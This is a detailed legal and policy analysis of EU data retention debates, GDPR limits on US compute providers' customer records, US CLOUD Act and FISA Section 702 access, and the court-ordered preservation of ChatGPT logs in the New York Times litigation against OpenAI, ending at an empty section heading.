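Many governments think the court's alternatives do not work. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Outcome Paper* (2025) summarises written comments from 15 member states and a wider discussion among governments. It reports that these governments regard traffic and location data as essential for investigating crimes that leave few other traces, such as sharing images of child sexual abuse. The data can also clear an innocent suspect.

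Police do not know in advance who will commit a crime or where, so targeted retention can easily miss first-time offenders. Selecting areas by crime rate could give murder victims in quiet villages less protection than those in cities. Several governments also worry that selecting people by criminal history would discriminate and undermine the presumption of innocence. Telecoms networks may not be able to separate data by area. Geographical targeting would be even harder for cloud services, because an attacker in one country can rent a machine in another.

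Governments regard quick freeze as useful but insufficient, because it can preserve only the records a company still has. Records that companies keep for their own purposes may last only days or weeks. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reports a warning from Europol and Eurojust, the EU's police and judicial cooperation agencies, that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive.

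These are serious arguments, and the most persuasive one for cloud computing is that victims often discover hacking late. But there is little evidence that blanket retention helps solve more crimes. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that police and prosecutors in a 2020 study for the Commission could not give reliable figures for how many cases had depended on retained data. They also describe a 2026 study of 11 countries that found lower crime rates at least a year after retention laws began. The reduction seemed to come from fear of surveillance rather than more arrests, and hackers who use stolen identities may not have that fear.

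The age of the records police request suggests that two years of retention is usually more than they need. In 2011, about 90 percent of the data they asked for was no more than six months old, and about 70 percent no more than three months. These figures may understate the demand for older data, because some countries required companies to keep data for only six months. In the 2020 study, police asked for older data in countries with retention laws than in those without, which suggests that their requests depend partly on what data is available.

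In 2023, a French Senate committee was sceptical of some critics' claim that the judges in Luxembourg don't understand police work. It noted that about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the court in its most important retention cases.

### The Commission's new initiative

The Commission began working towards a replacement for the 2006 directive in 2023, when it set up an expert group on police access to data. The group recommended common EU retention rules, and in June 2025 the Commission promised to assess the options. Its initial call for evidence drew over 5,000 responses, many strongly opposed, according to Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?*.

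The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment by March 2026 and possibly propose a law by the end of June. In July, González Vidal and Mildebrath found that it had published neither, and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made a proposal less certain. Cork Safety Alerts' *Minister O'Callaghan Advances EU Talks on Data Retention, Children's Rights* reported that justice ministers discussed a "forthcoming proposal" in Dublin that month. On 20 November, Berthélémy and Lund still referred to the Commission's "plans".

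Most governments want a retention period of about a year, and no less than six months. Some want the EU period to be a minimum so that they can require longer retention. They also want national security left out of the law entirely, which would give the CJEU less opportunity to review their most sweeping measures.

The EU has not decided whether a new law would cover cloud computing. The Commission has consulted on which kinds of company to include, and most governments favour the widest possible scope. Their suggestions in the Council paper include hosting companies, cloud storage, VPNs, payment services, food delivery firms and car makers. Many of these companies already fall under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which since August 2026 has let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to preserve or hand over data. The regulation covers only data a provider still has,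 so some governments want a retention duty with the same scope.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has warned that imposing retention on every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. It also rejects using the Hadopi ruling to justify keeping more than IP addresses. Microsoft would limit any duty to basic subscriber details and traffic data that providers already hold, and suggests that small firms and providers serving other businesses might need an exemption. The Berlin start-up's GPU provider could have to keep the login addresses of the start-up's engineers for a year under the broadest of the governments' suggestions, but it might have no new duty under Microsoft's exemption.

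## European customers of US compute providers

When a Berlin start-up rents computing power from an American provider, the provider's records about it are subject to both EU and US law. The GDPR governs what the provider may keep and for how long, and a US rule cannot by itself extend those periods. US law governs which records American officials can demand, including those an American company controls in Frankfurt. The GDPR does much more to make providers delete old records than to stop them from handing over the records they still have.

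### Which records are personal

The GDPR protects people, not companies, so part of a corporate customer's file falls outside it. It covers much more of a sole trader's file, because the business is not legally separate from its owner.

| Record | Berlin start-up | Berlin sole trader |
|---|---|---|
| Business name, address and main telephone number | Company data | Personal |
| Names, user names and email addresses of engineers | Personal | Personal |
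| Payment card | Personal if it carries an employee's name | Personal |
| Number of chips and hours rented | Company data | Personal |
| Access log | Personal | Personal |
| Name and address of the 30 percent shareholder | Personal | No separate shareholder |

Chip-hours are the least intrusive record for overseeing AI training, but even they are personal data when the customer is an individual. A provider may still record them if it has a legal basis and sets a date for deleting them.

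The shareholder also has a right to be notified. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a company that gets somebody's data from a third party must normally tell that person within a month. If a US rule made the provider ask the start-up for the shareholder's details, the provider would have to tell the shareholder why it held them, for how long, and whether it was sending them to the United States.

### Who is responsible for the account data

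Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor" only follows a controller's instructions. The start-up is normally the controller of any personal data in its training material, and the provider is its processor. But the provider is the controller of account data, because it decides for itself to send bills, look for fraud and keep a security log.

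A provider can be the processor of one copy of an access log and the controller of another. AWS arguably keeps the 90-day history it shows its customers as a processor, because that history is part of the service they pay for. A provider that keeps another copy for its own security is the controller of that copy.

The difference matters when a foreign government asks for the log. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) require a processor to tell the controller about such a request without undue delay and to follow the controller's instructions. The only exception is for secrecy rules in EU or national law, so a US gag order would not count. The start-up should therefore hear about a demand for the first copy but might never hear about one for the second.

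The GDPR clearly applies if the provider handles the account through an office or subsidiary in the EU, wherever its servers are. Whether it applies to an American GPU cloud with no European office is less certain. Article 3 covers such a company if it offers services to "data subjects" in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Data subjects include sole traders but not companies, so engineers at a German start-up might have to argue that the provider monitors them through its access log.

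### Why a US rule is not a "legal obligation"

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to keep personal data. Article 6(1)(c) covers processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, but under Article 6(3) that obligation must come from EU or member state law. If the US Commerce Department finalised its 2024 record-keeping proposal, the rule would bind American providers without giving them a basis under Article 6(1)(c).

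Without this restriction, any foreign legislature could authorise companies to store Europeans' data without a European court testing whether the law was proportionate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) confirms that a foreign authority's request "does not in itself constitute a legal basis".

An international agreement could create the missing obligation if it let American officials send requests directly to companies in Europe. The EDPB knew of few such agreements in June 2025, and its one example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force. Germany or the EU could also create the obligation by passing a retention law that stays within the CJEU's limits on blanket retention.

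Contract and consent are also weak legal bases. The rental contract does not require the provider to keep an engineer's login times for two years after it ends. Consent must be freely given, and an engineer can hardly refuse when the employer has already chosen the provider. The EDPB rules out contract as a basis for answering foreign requests and considers consent usually inappropriate when a request involves official powers.

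A provider that followed the US rule in full could face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The proposed US civil fine is much lower for a typical account, but a wilful violation could lead to prison, so executives might reasonably worry more about the US penalty.

### Relying on legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company process personal data for its own or another party's "legitimate interests". The company must identify a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Preventing fraud and protecting a network qualify, according to the GDPR's preamble. A compute provider can therefore keep an access log for as long as it realistically uses the log to find intruders.

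The provider cannot keep the log longer just because American investigators might want it. The EDPB draws this conclusion from *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), in which the CJEU considered whether Meta could collect and store users' data to help the police. A private company cannot use legitimate interests to stockpile data for law enforcement if the storage is unrelated to its own commercial activity.

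If a provider could rely on avoiding a US fine as a commercial interest, any foreign law with penalties would become a valid reason to store data, and the limit in Article 6(3) would have no practical effect. The EDPB has considered a similar argument about US demands for data and concluded that people's rights would outweigh the company's wish to avoid penalties. It limited that conclusion to the circumstances it considered, so a provider could still argue that its own case is different.

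Disclosing data after a request is a separate matter from storing it in advance. The EDPB accepts that legitimate interests might support a disclosure to a foreign authority in exceptional circumstances. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, interprets the Meta judgment more strictly. In its comment on the guidelines, it argued that even later sharing of data cannot be a legitimate interest unless it relates directly to the company's own activity. Both interpretations would probably let a provider report an attack on its own machines, but only the EDPB's might let it answer an American request about a customer who attacked somebody else.

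### Sending the file to the American parent

Many providers run one billing and security system for the whole group, so the Berlin file may reach the United States on the day the start-up signs up. The GDPR treats this as a transfer, which needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground in the regulation's chapter on transfers. The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough.

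The CJEU has struck down two of these decisions for the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that in both cases US surveillance practices failed to meet EU standards for privacy and redress. The 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II*, dealt largely with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The CJEU found that US law did not limit this surveillance to what was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans had no independent body to turn to, because the ombudsperson who handled complaints could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

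President Biden addressed both findings in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. The order requires signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and it led to a Data Protection Review Court that can give agencies binding orders. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers only US companies that join and publicly commit to its principles. Those principles still permit disclosures that US law requires, so the framework lets the provider send the Berlin file to its parent but does not protect the file from US officials.

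Philippe Latombe, a French politician, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that agencies could collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It relied on rules that protect the review court's judges from dismissal without cause, and accepted that those judges could review bulk collection afterwards. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* notes that the court required protection to be substantially equivalent to the EU's, but not necessarily identical.

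Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*. He asks the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision or send the case back, according to the notice of his appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. It might never reach the main arguments, because the Commission disputes Latombe's right to bring the case and the General Court dismissed the claim without settling that point.

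If the framework were no longer valid, most providers would rely on standard contractual clauses, model terms that the Commission has approved. Since *Schrems II*, a company using these clauses must check whether US law undermines them and add safeguards if it does. Encryption can protect the start-up's stored training data if only the start-up has the key. It does little to protect account data, because the provider must be able to read card numbers and login records to use them.

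### The US oversight bodies

The framework depends on American bodies whose independence has become less secure since 2023. One is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews how intelligence agencies apply Order 14086 and which the Attorney General consults when choosing judges for the review court. President Trump removed three of the Board's members in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. The removals did not help Latombe in the General Court, because the court judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023.

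Another is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that break their promises under the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the FTC's independence, with major implications for transfers. Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that the EU and US officials who oversee the framework told a conference in November that the ruling did not threaten its core functions. Neither noyb nor the officials are neutral, since the officials run the framework and noyb's founder brought the cases that ended its two predecessors.

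noyb has a serious argument, because the EU Charter requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. The officials can answer that the standard is equivalence, which leaves the Court of Justice some room to accept a different kind of regulator. In any case, the FTC mainly affects what a provider does with the Berlin file commercially.

Intelligence access depends more on the review court, which the executive branch created by order and regulation, without a statute. A later Attorney General could rewrite the judges' protections without Congress's approval. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) calls the framework politically fragile for similar reasons. A provider planning to store European records in the United States for years would be unwise to assume that its current legal basis will last that long.

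### A demand from an American prosecutor

Suppose the start-up closes its five-year account on 31 January 2032. On 1 March, an American prosecutor investigating a cyberattack asks for the start-up's records, which the provider keeps in Frankfurt.

Storing data abroad used to give US providers a plausible defence against demands for it. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, and a US appeals court sided with the company in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce records in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they are stored. An American parent will normally control its German subsidiary's files, so it would have to produce those too. The Act creates no new kind of demand, so prosecutors still need whichever subpoena, order or warrant the Stored Communications Act requires.

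Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order or official decision that requires a disclosure is enforceable in the EU only if an international agreement supports it. According to the EDPB, this covers official requests of every kind, whatever the foreign authority calls them. How much protection the article gives depends heavily on which company receives the demand.

| Recipient of the demand | Where the records are | Position under EU law |
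|---|---|---|
| German subsidiary | Frankfurt | Article 48 applies; the subsidiary should generally refer the prosecutor to the German authorities |
| American parent | Frankfurt | Article 48 does not apply, but sending the file to the parent is a transfer and needs a legal basis |
| American parent | Already in the United States | No new transfer from Europe; the GDPR may still govern the parent's disclosure |

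The EU and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2010, under which the prosecutor can ask German authorities to get the records. This is slower than a subpoena to the parent, but a German authority checks the request. A prosecutor has little reason to use the agreement if the subpoena will produce the same records. The EDPB states that a demand on a parent in its own country falls outside Article 48, and that an adequacy decision may cover the resulting transfer. Article 48 therefore protects the start-up least when the prosecutor subpoenas the parent, which is the most likely case.

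The adequacy decision does not supply a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A subsidiary that sends the file only because of the demand would have to rely on legitimate interests, which is a doubtful basis. If its parent already had a copy for ordinary billing, the subsidiary would not need to send anything. Keeping the normal copy in Europe therefore has some legal value, even though the parent can still face contempt proceedings in the United States for refusing to produce it.

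If there is no adequacy decision and no suitable safeguards are in place, Article 49 allows transfers in a few special situations. One exception covers transfers for important reasons of public interest, provided EU or national law recognises that interest. Stopping a serious cyberattack could qualify. Another covers transfers needed for legal claims. The EDPB interprets all these exceptions narrowly and says they mainly concern occasional, non-repetitive transfers. A single disclosure about a suspected attacker might fit, but the 2024 proposal's automatic reports on foreign AI training would not, because providers would have to file one every time a customer met the conditions.

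The provider can also ask a US judge to weigh the demand against its European duties, but the judge can still enforce the demand.

### Section 702 and data centres

Section 702 allowed the government to target foreigners outside the United States to obtain foreign intelligence, without suspecting them of a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit general rules for choosing targets and handling data, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve for up to a year. Officials can then direct "electronic communication service providers" to help, without a court order for each target.

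The target may be a company or a person. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026) cites Apple's transparency report, which lists stored files, subscriber details and connection records among the things a FISA order can require. An agency could therefore seek the start-up's training data, its access log or both.

In April 2024 Congress expanded the definition of a provider to include any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The change followed secret rulings that one company, which press reports identified as a data centre operator, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to companies of that kind, but the promise is not in the statute.

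The amendment changes less for an ordinary GPU cloud than its wording suggests, because the definition already covered anyone offering computer processing to the public. It has more effect on clouds that serve only a few chosen clients and on landlords whose buildings house another company's machines. Such a landlord has no customer records to hand over, but it can give an agency access to the equipment.

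### How Congress let Section 702 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The Trump administration wanted an 18-month renewal without reforms, which members of both parties opposed. Congress instead extended the law to 30 April, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. A second act from the U.S. Congress (2026) moved the date to 12 June. The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. It had never lapsed before, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) points out. (EPIC is an American privacy group.)

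Collection nevertheless continues because the surveillance court approved a new certification in March 2026, and the law keeps existing certifications and directives in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027.

The Congressional Research Service considered whether providers might now refuse to help. Providers keep their legal immunity for obeying a directive and can still challenge one in the surveillance court, but the court can order them to comply and hold them in contempt if they don't. In 2008, the court similarly enforced a directive after an earlier surveillance law had expired.

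In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore Section 702, and some members wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. The campaign group Demand Progress announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) that it and 26 other groups had signed a letter against this plan. The anoni.net community reports that Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

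The main reform under debate, backed by privacy groups, would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications, so it would not help the Berlin engineers. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could help customers of any nationality.

The Berlin start-up would gain more if Congress did nothing. After March 2027 the government would generally need a separate FISA order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary private start-up would not meet that test. But two senior senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Agencies can also collect intelligence abroad under powers that do not depend on Section 702.

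### The government's safeguards and the critics' reply

The US government says that Section 702 surveillance is targeted and valuable. It estimates that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, or roughly one for every 23,000 people outside the United States. It also claims that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme (Michigan Public, 2026). A court approves the programme's rules each year, and Executive Order 14086 limits surveillance of foreigners as well as Americans.

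A Berlin engineer can complain through a German data protection authority without proving that any surveillance took place. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and the engineer can then apply to the Data Protection Review Court. The start-up cannot complain, because the procedure is only for individuals. The procedure also covers only intelligence collection, so it would not help against the prosecutor's subpoena.

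Critics reply that this leaves Europeans unable to check what happened. The engineer would learn only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without being told which. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling also remained secret in late November. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC has sued to obtain it.

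The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was 34 percent higher than in 2024. No comparable figure shows how often US agencies search for Europeans' data.

Judging by the number of targets, very few start-ups are likely ever to attract an intelligence agency's attention. The legal objection remains, because a foreign company can become a target without doing anything wrong. A Berlin company developing advanced AI, for example, might well interest an agency.

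### Clouds under European control

A "sovereign cloud" affects these demands only if it changes who controls the records. AWS offers one that keeps customers' account and billing records in the EU and operates through German companies. Amazon owns those companies, so an American court would probably find that Amazon controls the records too.

S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, offers Google's cloud technology under its own management. The customer's contract and account file are with S3NS, so a subpoena to Google should not produce them. S3NS could still face US demands for records if it did enough business in the United States. For the Berlin start-up, the provider it contracts with and that provider's owner matter more than the location of the server.

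### What the provider could lawfully keep

The GDPR does not set fixed retention periods, so providers have to base them on other European laws or their own needs. German tax law requires companies to keep invoices for eight years from the end of the calendar year. Most contract claims in Germany expire three years after the end of the year in which they arose. France's data protection authority recommends keeping ordinary security logs for six months to a year.

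These periods suggest the following limits if the start-up contracts with a German subsidiary.

| Record | European reason for keeping it | Likely limit | Could the provider keep it for two years after closure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices with the company's name and address | Tax law | Eight years | Yes |
| Contract and account holder's contact details | Possible legal claims | About three years after closure | Yes |
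| Full card number | Payment disputes | About 13 months after the last payment | Probably not |
| Access log | Security | Six to 12 months after each entry | No |
| Shareholder's name | Sanctions check, if one is needed | Until the check is complete, then a dated result | Doubtful |
| Shareholder's telephone number and home address | Usually none | Should not collect them | No |

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the two-year US rule conflicts with data minimisation. The objection is right for the access log and most of the shareholder's details, but wrong for company data and invoices, which European tax law requires the provider to keep for longer than the US rule would. The group also conflated two principles. A duty to delete old logs comes from storage limitation, while minimisation is the reason the provider should not ask for the shareholder's telephone number.

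A provider could avoid part of the conflict by reading the US draft narrowly. For instance, it could keep a transaction number instead of a card number, and only the logins that help verify who controls the account. A contract with the German subsidiary might avoid the rule altogether, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

The retention period largely determines what the prosecutor finds in March 2032. With 60 log entries a day, a provider that kept everything would still have about 109,500. If it deleted each entry after 12 months, it would have the entries from 1 March 2031 to 31 January 2032:

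337 days × 60 = 20,220 entries

With a six-month limit, 9,180 would remain. The subpoena, the CLOUD Act and Article 48 would be the same in each case.

The prosecutor could also send a preservation request while seeking a court order. The request still would not create a legal obligation under Article 6(3). But preserving one account's records for a short time after a specific attack is much easier to defend as a legitimate interest than keeping two years of records on every foreign customer.

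## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep every ChatGPT conversation that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users in Europe. The order went much further than a prosecutor's preservation request, which freezes the records of a named account. It arose from a copyright suit between private companies, not from a record-keeping law. It covered users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers, whereas the duties on compute providers concern names, payments and logins. The requirement to keep newly deleted chats lasted about four and a half months, and OpenAI still held many of them after that.

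### What OpenAI had promised to delete

OpenAI stores chats so that users can return to them. In 2025 users could delete a single chat or a whole account, or open a "Temporary Chat" that disappeared when they closed it. OpenAI promised to delete this data from its systems within 30 days. Businesses can also use its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI normally deleted API logs automatically after 30 days.

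OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains which customers the order affected.

| Service | Normal practice | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days | Exempt |
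| Ordinary API | OpenAI removes logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| API with "zero data retention" | OpenAI never logs the requests or answers | Nothing to keep |

OpenAI's policies made an exception for data it was legally required to keep, so obeying the order did not strictly break its promise to delete chats. But someone who deleted a conversation about an illness would hardly have expected it to be kept because of a newspaper's lawsuit.

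### Why the court wanted deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations later joined the litigation. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for people who have not paid for them. Chat logs are the most direct evidence on the second allegation.

In the United States, a company that is in a lawsuit, or can reasonably expect one, must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. It usually does so through a "litigation hold", an internal instruction to suspend routine deletion. The duty to preserve applies even without a court order, but the two sides often disagree about how far it goes. News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by the Times and the other news organisations, says that on 23 January 2024 the Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output. In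 its own filing, OpenAI (2025) says it replied in February that keeping every chat indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible, and that the Times did not object for ten months.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who was managing the exchange of evidence, refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and whether any law prevented it from keeping them. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep them without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

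Her main concern was that the remaining chats could be misleading. She imagined a user who had found a way around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and deleted everything. If 60 in every million chats reproduced an article, and users deleted 40 of those 60 but only a tenth of the rest, 20 such chats would remain among about 900,000, or 22 per million. Even a large sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying by almost two-thirds.

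OpenAI objected that nobody had shown real users read articles this way, or deleted chats to hide it. It already had tens of billions of retained chats to sample. The Times had conceded that its examples of copied articles did not reflect how the average person uses ChatGPT. District judge Sidney Stein still upheld the order on 26 June, finding it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete evidence of infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

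That is a low standard for a measure affecting so many people, but the court had a good reason to act before it had proof. Nobody could recover a chat once it was purged, and the court could end the hold at any time. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare a sample of the deleted chats with the retained ones, which would test the assumption that people who deleted their chats had more to hide. The public copy of the News Plaintiffs' 2026 filing blacks out the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assumption was correct.

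The paywall argument was weaker for the API. Its customers could not selectively delete incriminating logs, because OpenAI deleted all of them on the same schedule. The plaintiffs' problem with the API was that, without an order, hardly any logs would remain for either side to examine.

The order did not give the Times access to the preserved data. OpenAI kept it in a separate store that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports Wang's assurances that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". Users had little say in the order. The court rejected on procedural grounds a motion to intervene that objected to the intrusion on people with no stake in the case.

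### How European users were treated

At first, the order did not exempt European users. OpenAI addressed the question of whether the order violated the GDPR on its website, but answered only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. A US court order does not by itself count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so the two may have conflicted.

The New York court never resolved the issue. Wang had asked for the legal reason why OpenAI could not keep the chats, "as opposed to why you would not". In its letter of 14 May, OpenAI wrote that the order required it to disregard legal and regulatory commitments, but that it was taking what steps it could to comply. Wang treated that as an answer to her question and refused on 16 May to reconsider the order.

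The two sides eventually negotiated an end to OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests "originating from within" the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

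Suppose an engineer at each start-up deleted a personal ChatGPT conversation on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have purged both conversations by 1 July. Instead, it had to keep the Berlin engineer's until the October agreement, about 100 days longer than normal, and the Ohio engineer's for even longer. The exemption depended on where the request came from, so it would not have covered a conversation the Berlin engineer typed while visiting Ohio.

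The exemption did not cover accounts associated with nearly 90 website domains that the plaintiffs had listed, including some Spanish and British ones. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving chats from those accounts, wherever the users were.

In an October update, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted from mid-April were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) takes the agreement as a sign that courts will narrow a broad hold if companies document its cost and the privacy conflicts. It advises companies to build systems that can suspend deletion by user, region or product. A company with such a system could at least offer a judge a narrower option than keeping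 everything.

### The demand for 20 million chats

The plaintiffs also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI compresses old logs and said it could not search them without decompressing them first, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The plaintiffs proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. It was therefore separate from the chats kept under the preservation order.

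In October 2025 the plaintiffs asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI refused because it had expected to search the chats and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in a ruling dated 7 November, which the court entered on 10 November. On 3 December she declined to reconsider. The next day she extended the order to the authors suing OpenAI in related cases, but paused that part while OpenAI appealed.

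OpenAI had been removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the chats. In its December appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing these details does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It can also fail to hide the person's identity. After AOL released the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. OpenAI added that the court had excused the Times from producing its own staff's chat logs, which contained similar private material.

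OpenAI proposed to search the sample for passages matching the plaintiffs' articles. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of chats would be relevant:

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200 chats

20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200 chats

Software could sort the rest by topic, without anyone on the plaintiffs' side reading them.

Wang considered the other chats relevant too, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on people using ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news. If OpenAI wants to argue that nearly all use is harmless, it is fair to let its opponents check. She thought three things protected users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the parties could do with the data. Stein affirmed her rulings on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance,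 as MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, and topic labels might have been enough to show how most people use ChatGPT. But the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent's searches, and they soon accused OpenAI of misleading them about what it could search.

### What has happened since

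OpenAI first produced the sample on 15 December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. In March she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts.

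On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI had tools all along to search chats for their articles, and that it already held 78 million chats with identifying details removed while telling the court that preparing 20 million would be a heavy burden. They also allege that OpenAI kept deleting data after the preservation order, and so had to replace more than a million of the chats selected for the sample. If users deleted those chats before 26 September 2025, OpenAI should have kept them under the order.

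These are the plaintiffs' accusations. The claim that OpenAI took no steps to comply is hard to reconcile with the October agreement, in which both sides referred to separate data tables OpenAI created in response to the order. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

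### How a litigation hold differs from a record-keeping law

The OpenAI order bound one company because of one dispute, unlike India's directions, which apply to every cloud provider. It lasted "until further order of the Court" and did not require OpenAI to identify anyone or create new kinds of record. A judge could hear objections and adjust it within months, which is much harder with a statute. But users could not have known about it in advance, because no published rule set out what a court might order a company to keep or for how long.

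A compute provider could face a similar hold, though it would probably cover different data. If a publisher sued the Berlin start-up in New York over articles in its training data, the start-up would have to preserve its own code and data on the rented machines. The publisher might also subpoena the provider's billing and login records to establish when the training took place and who ran it. The Stored Communications Act limits the disclosure of such customer records to government bodies, but not to private litigants. The publisher would then be using records kept for billing and security for a purpose that neither the provider nor the engineers had in mind. The principle of purpose limitation is meant to prevent this kind of reuse.

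Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, puts much of the blame on OpenAI for storing so much data. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," he told Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). That is somewhat unfair, because users like to reread old chats, but it explains why the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention. OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve, so their contracts protected them more reliably than a promise to delete within 30 days. The software developer Simon Willison thought that paying API customers might move to competitors whose retention terms no court order had overridden.

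Compute customers could seek similar terms, for example that the provider will not log their engineers' IP addresses or will delete each entry after a week. A record-keeping mandate would limit that choice. Under India's directions, a provider must keep a customer file whatever its contract says, and once the file exists, both the police and private litigants can ask for it.

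## Breaches of stored identity, payment and access records

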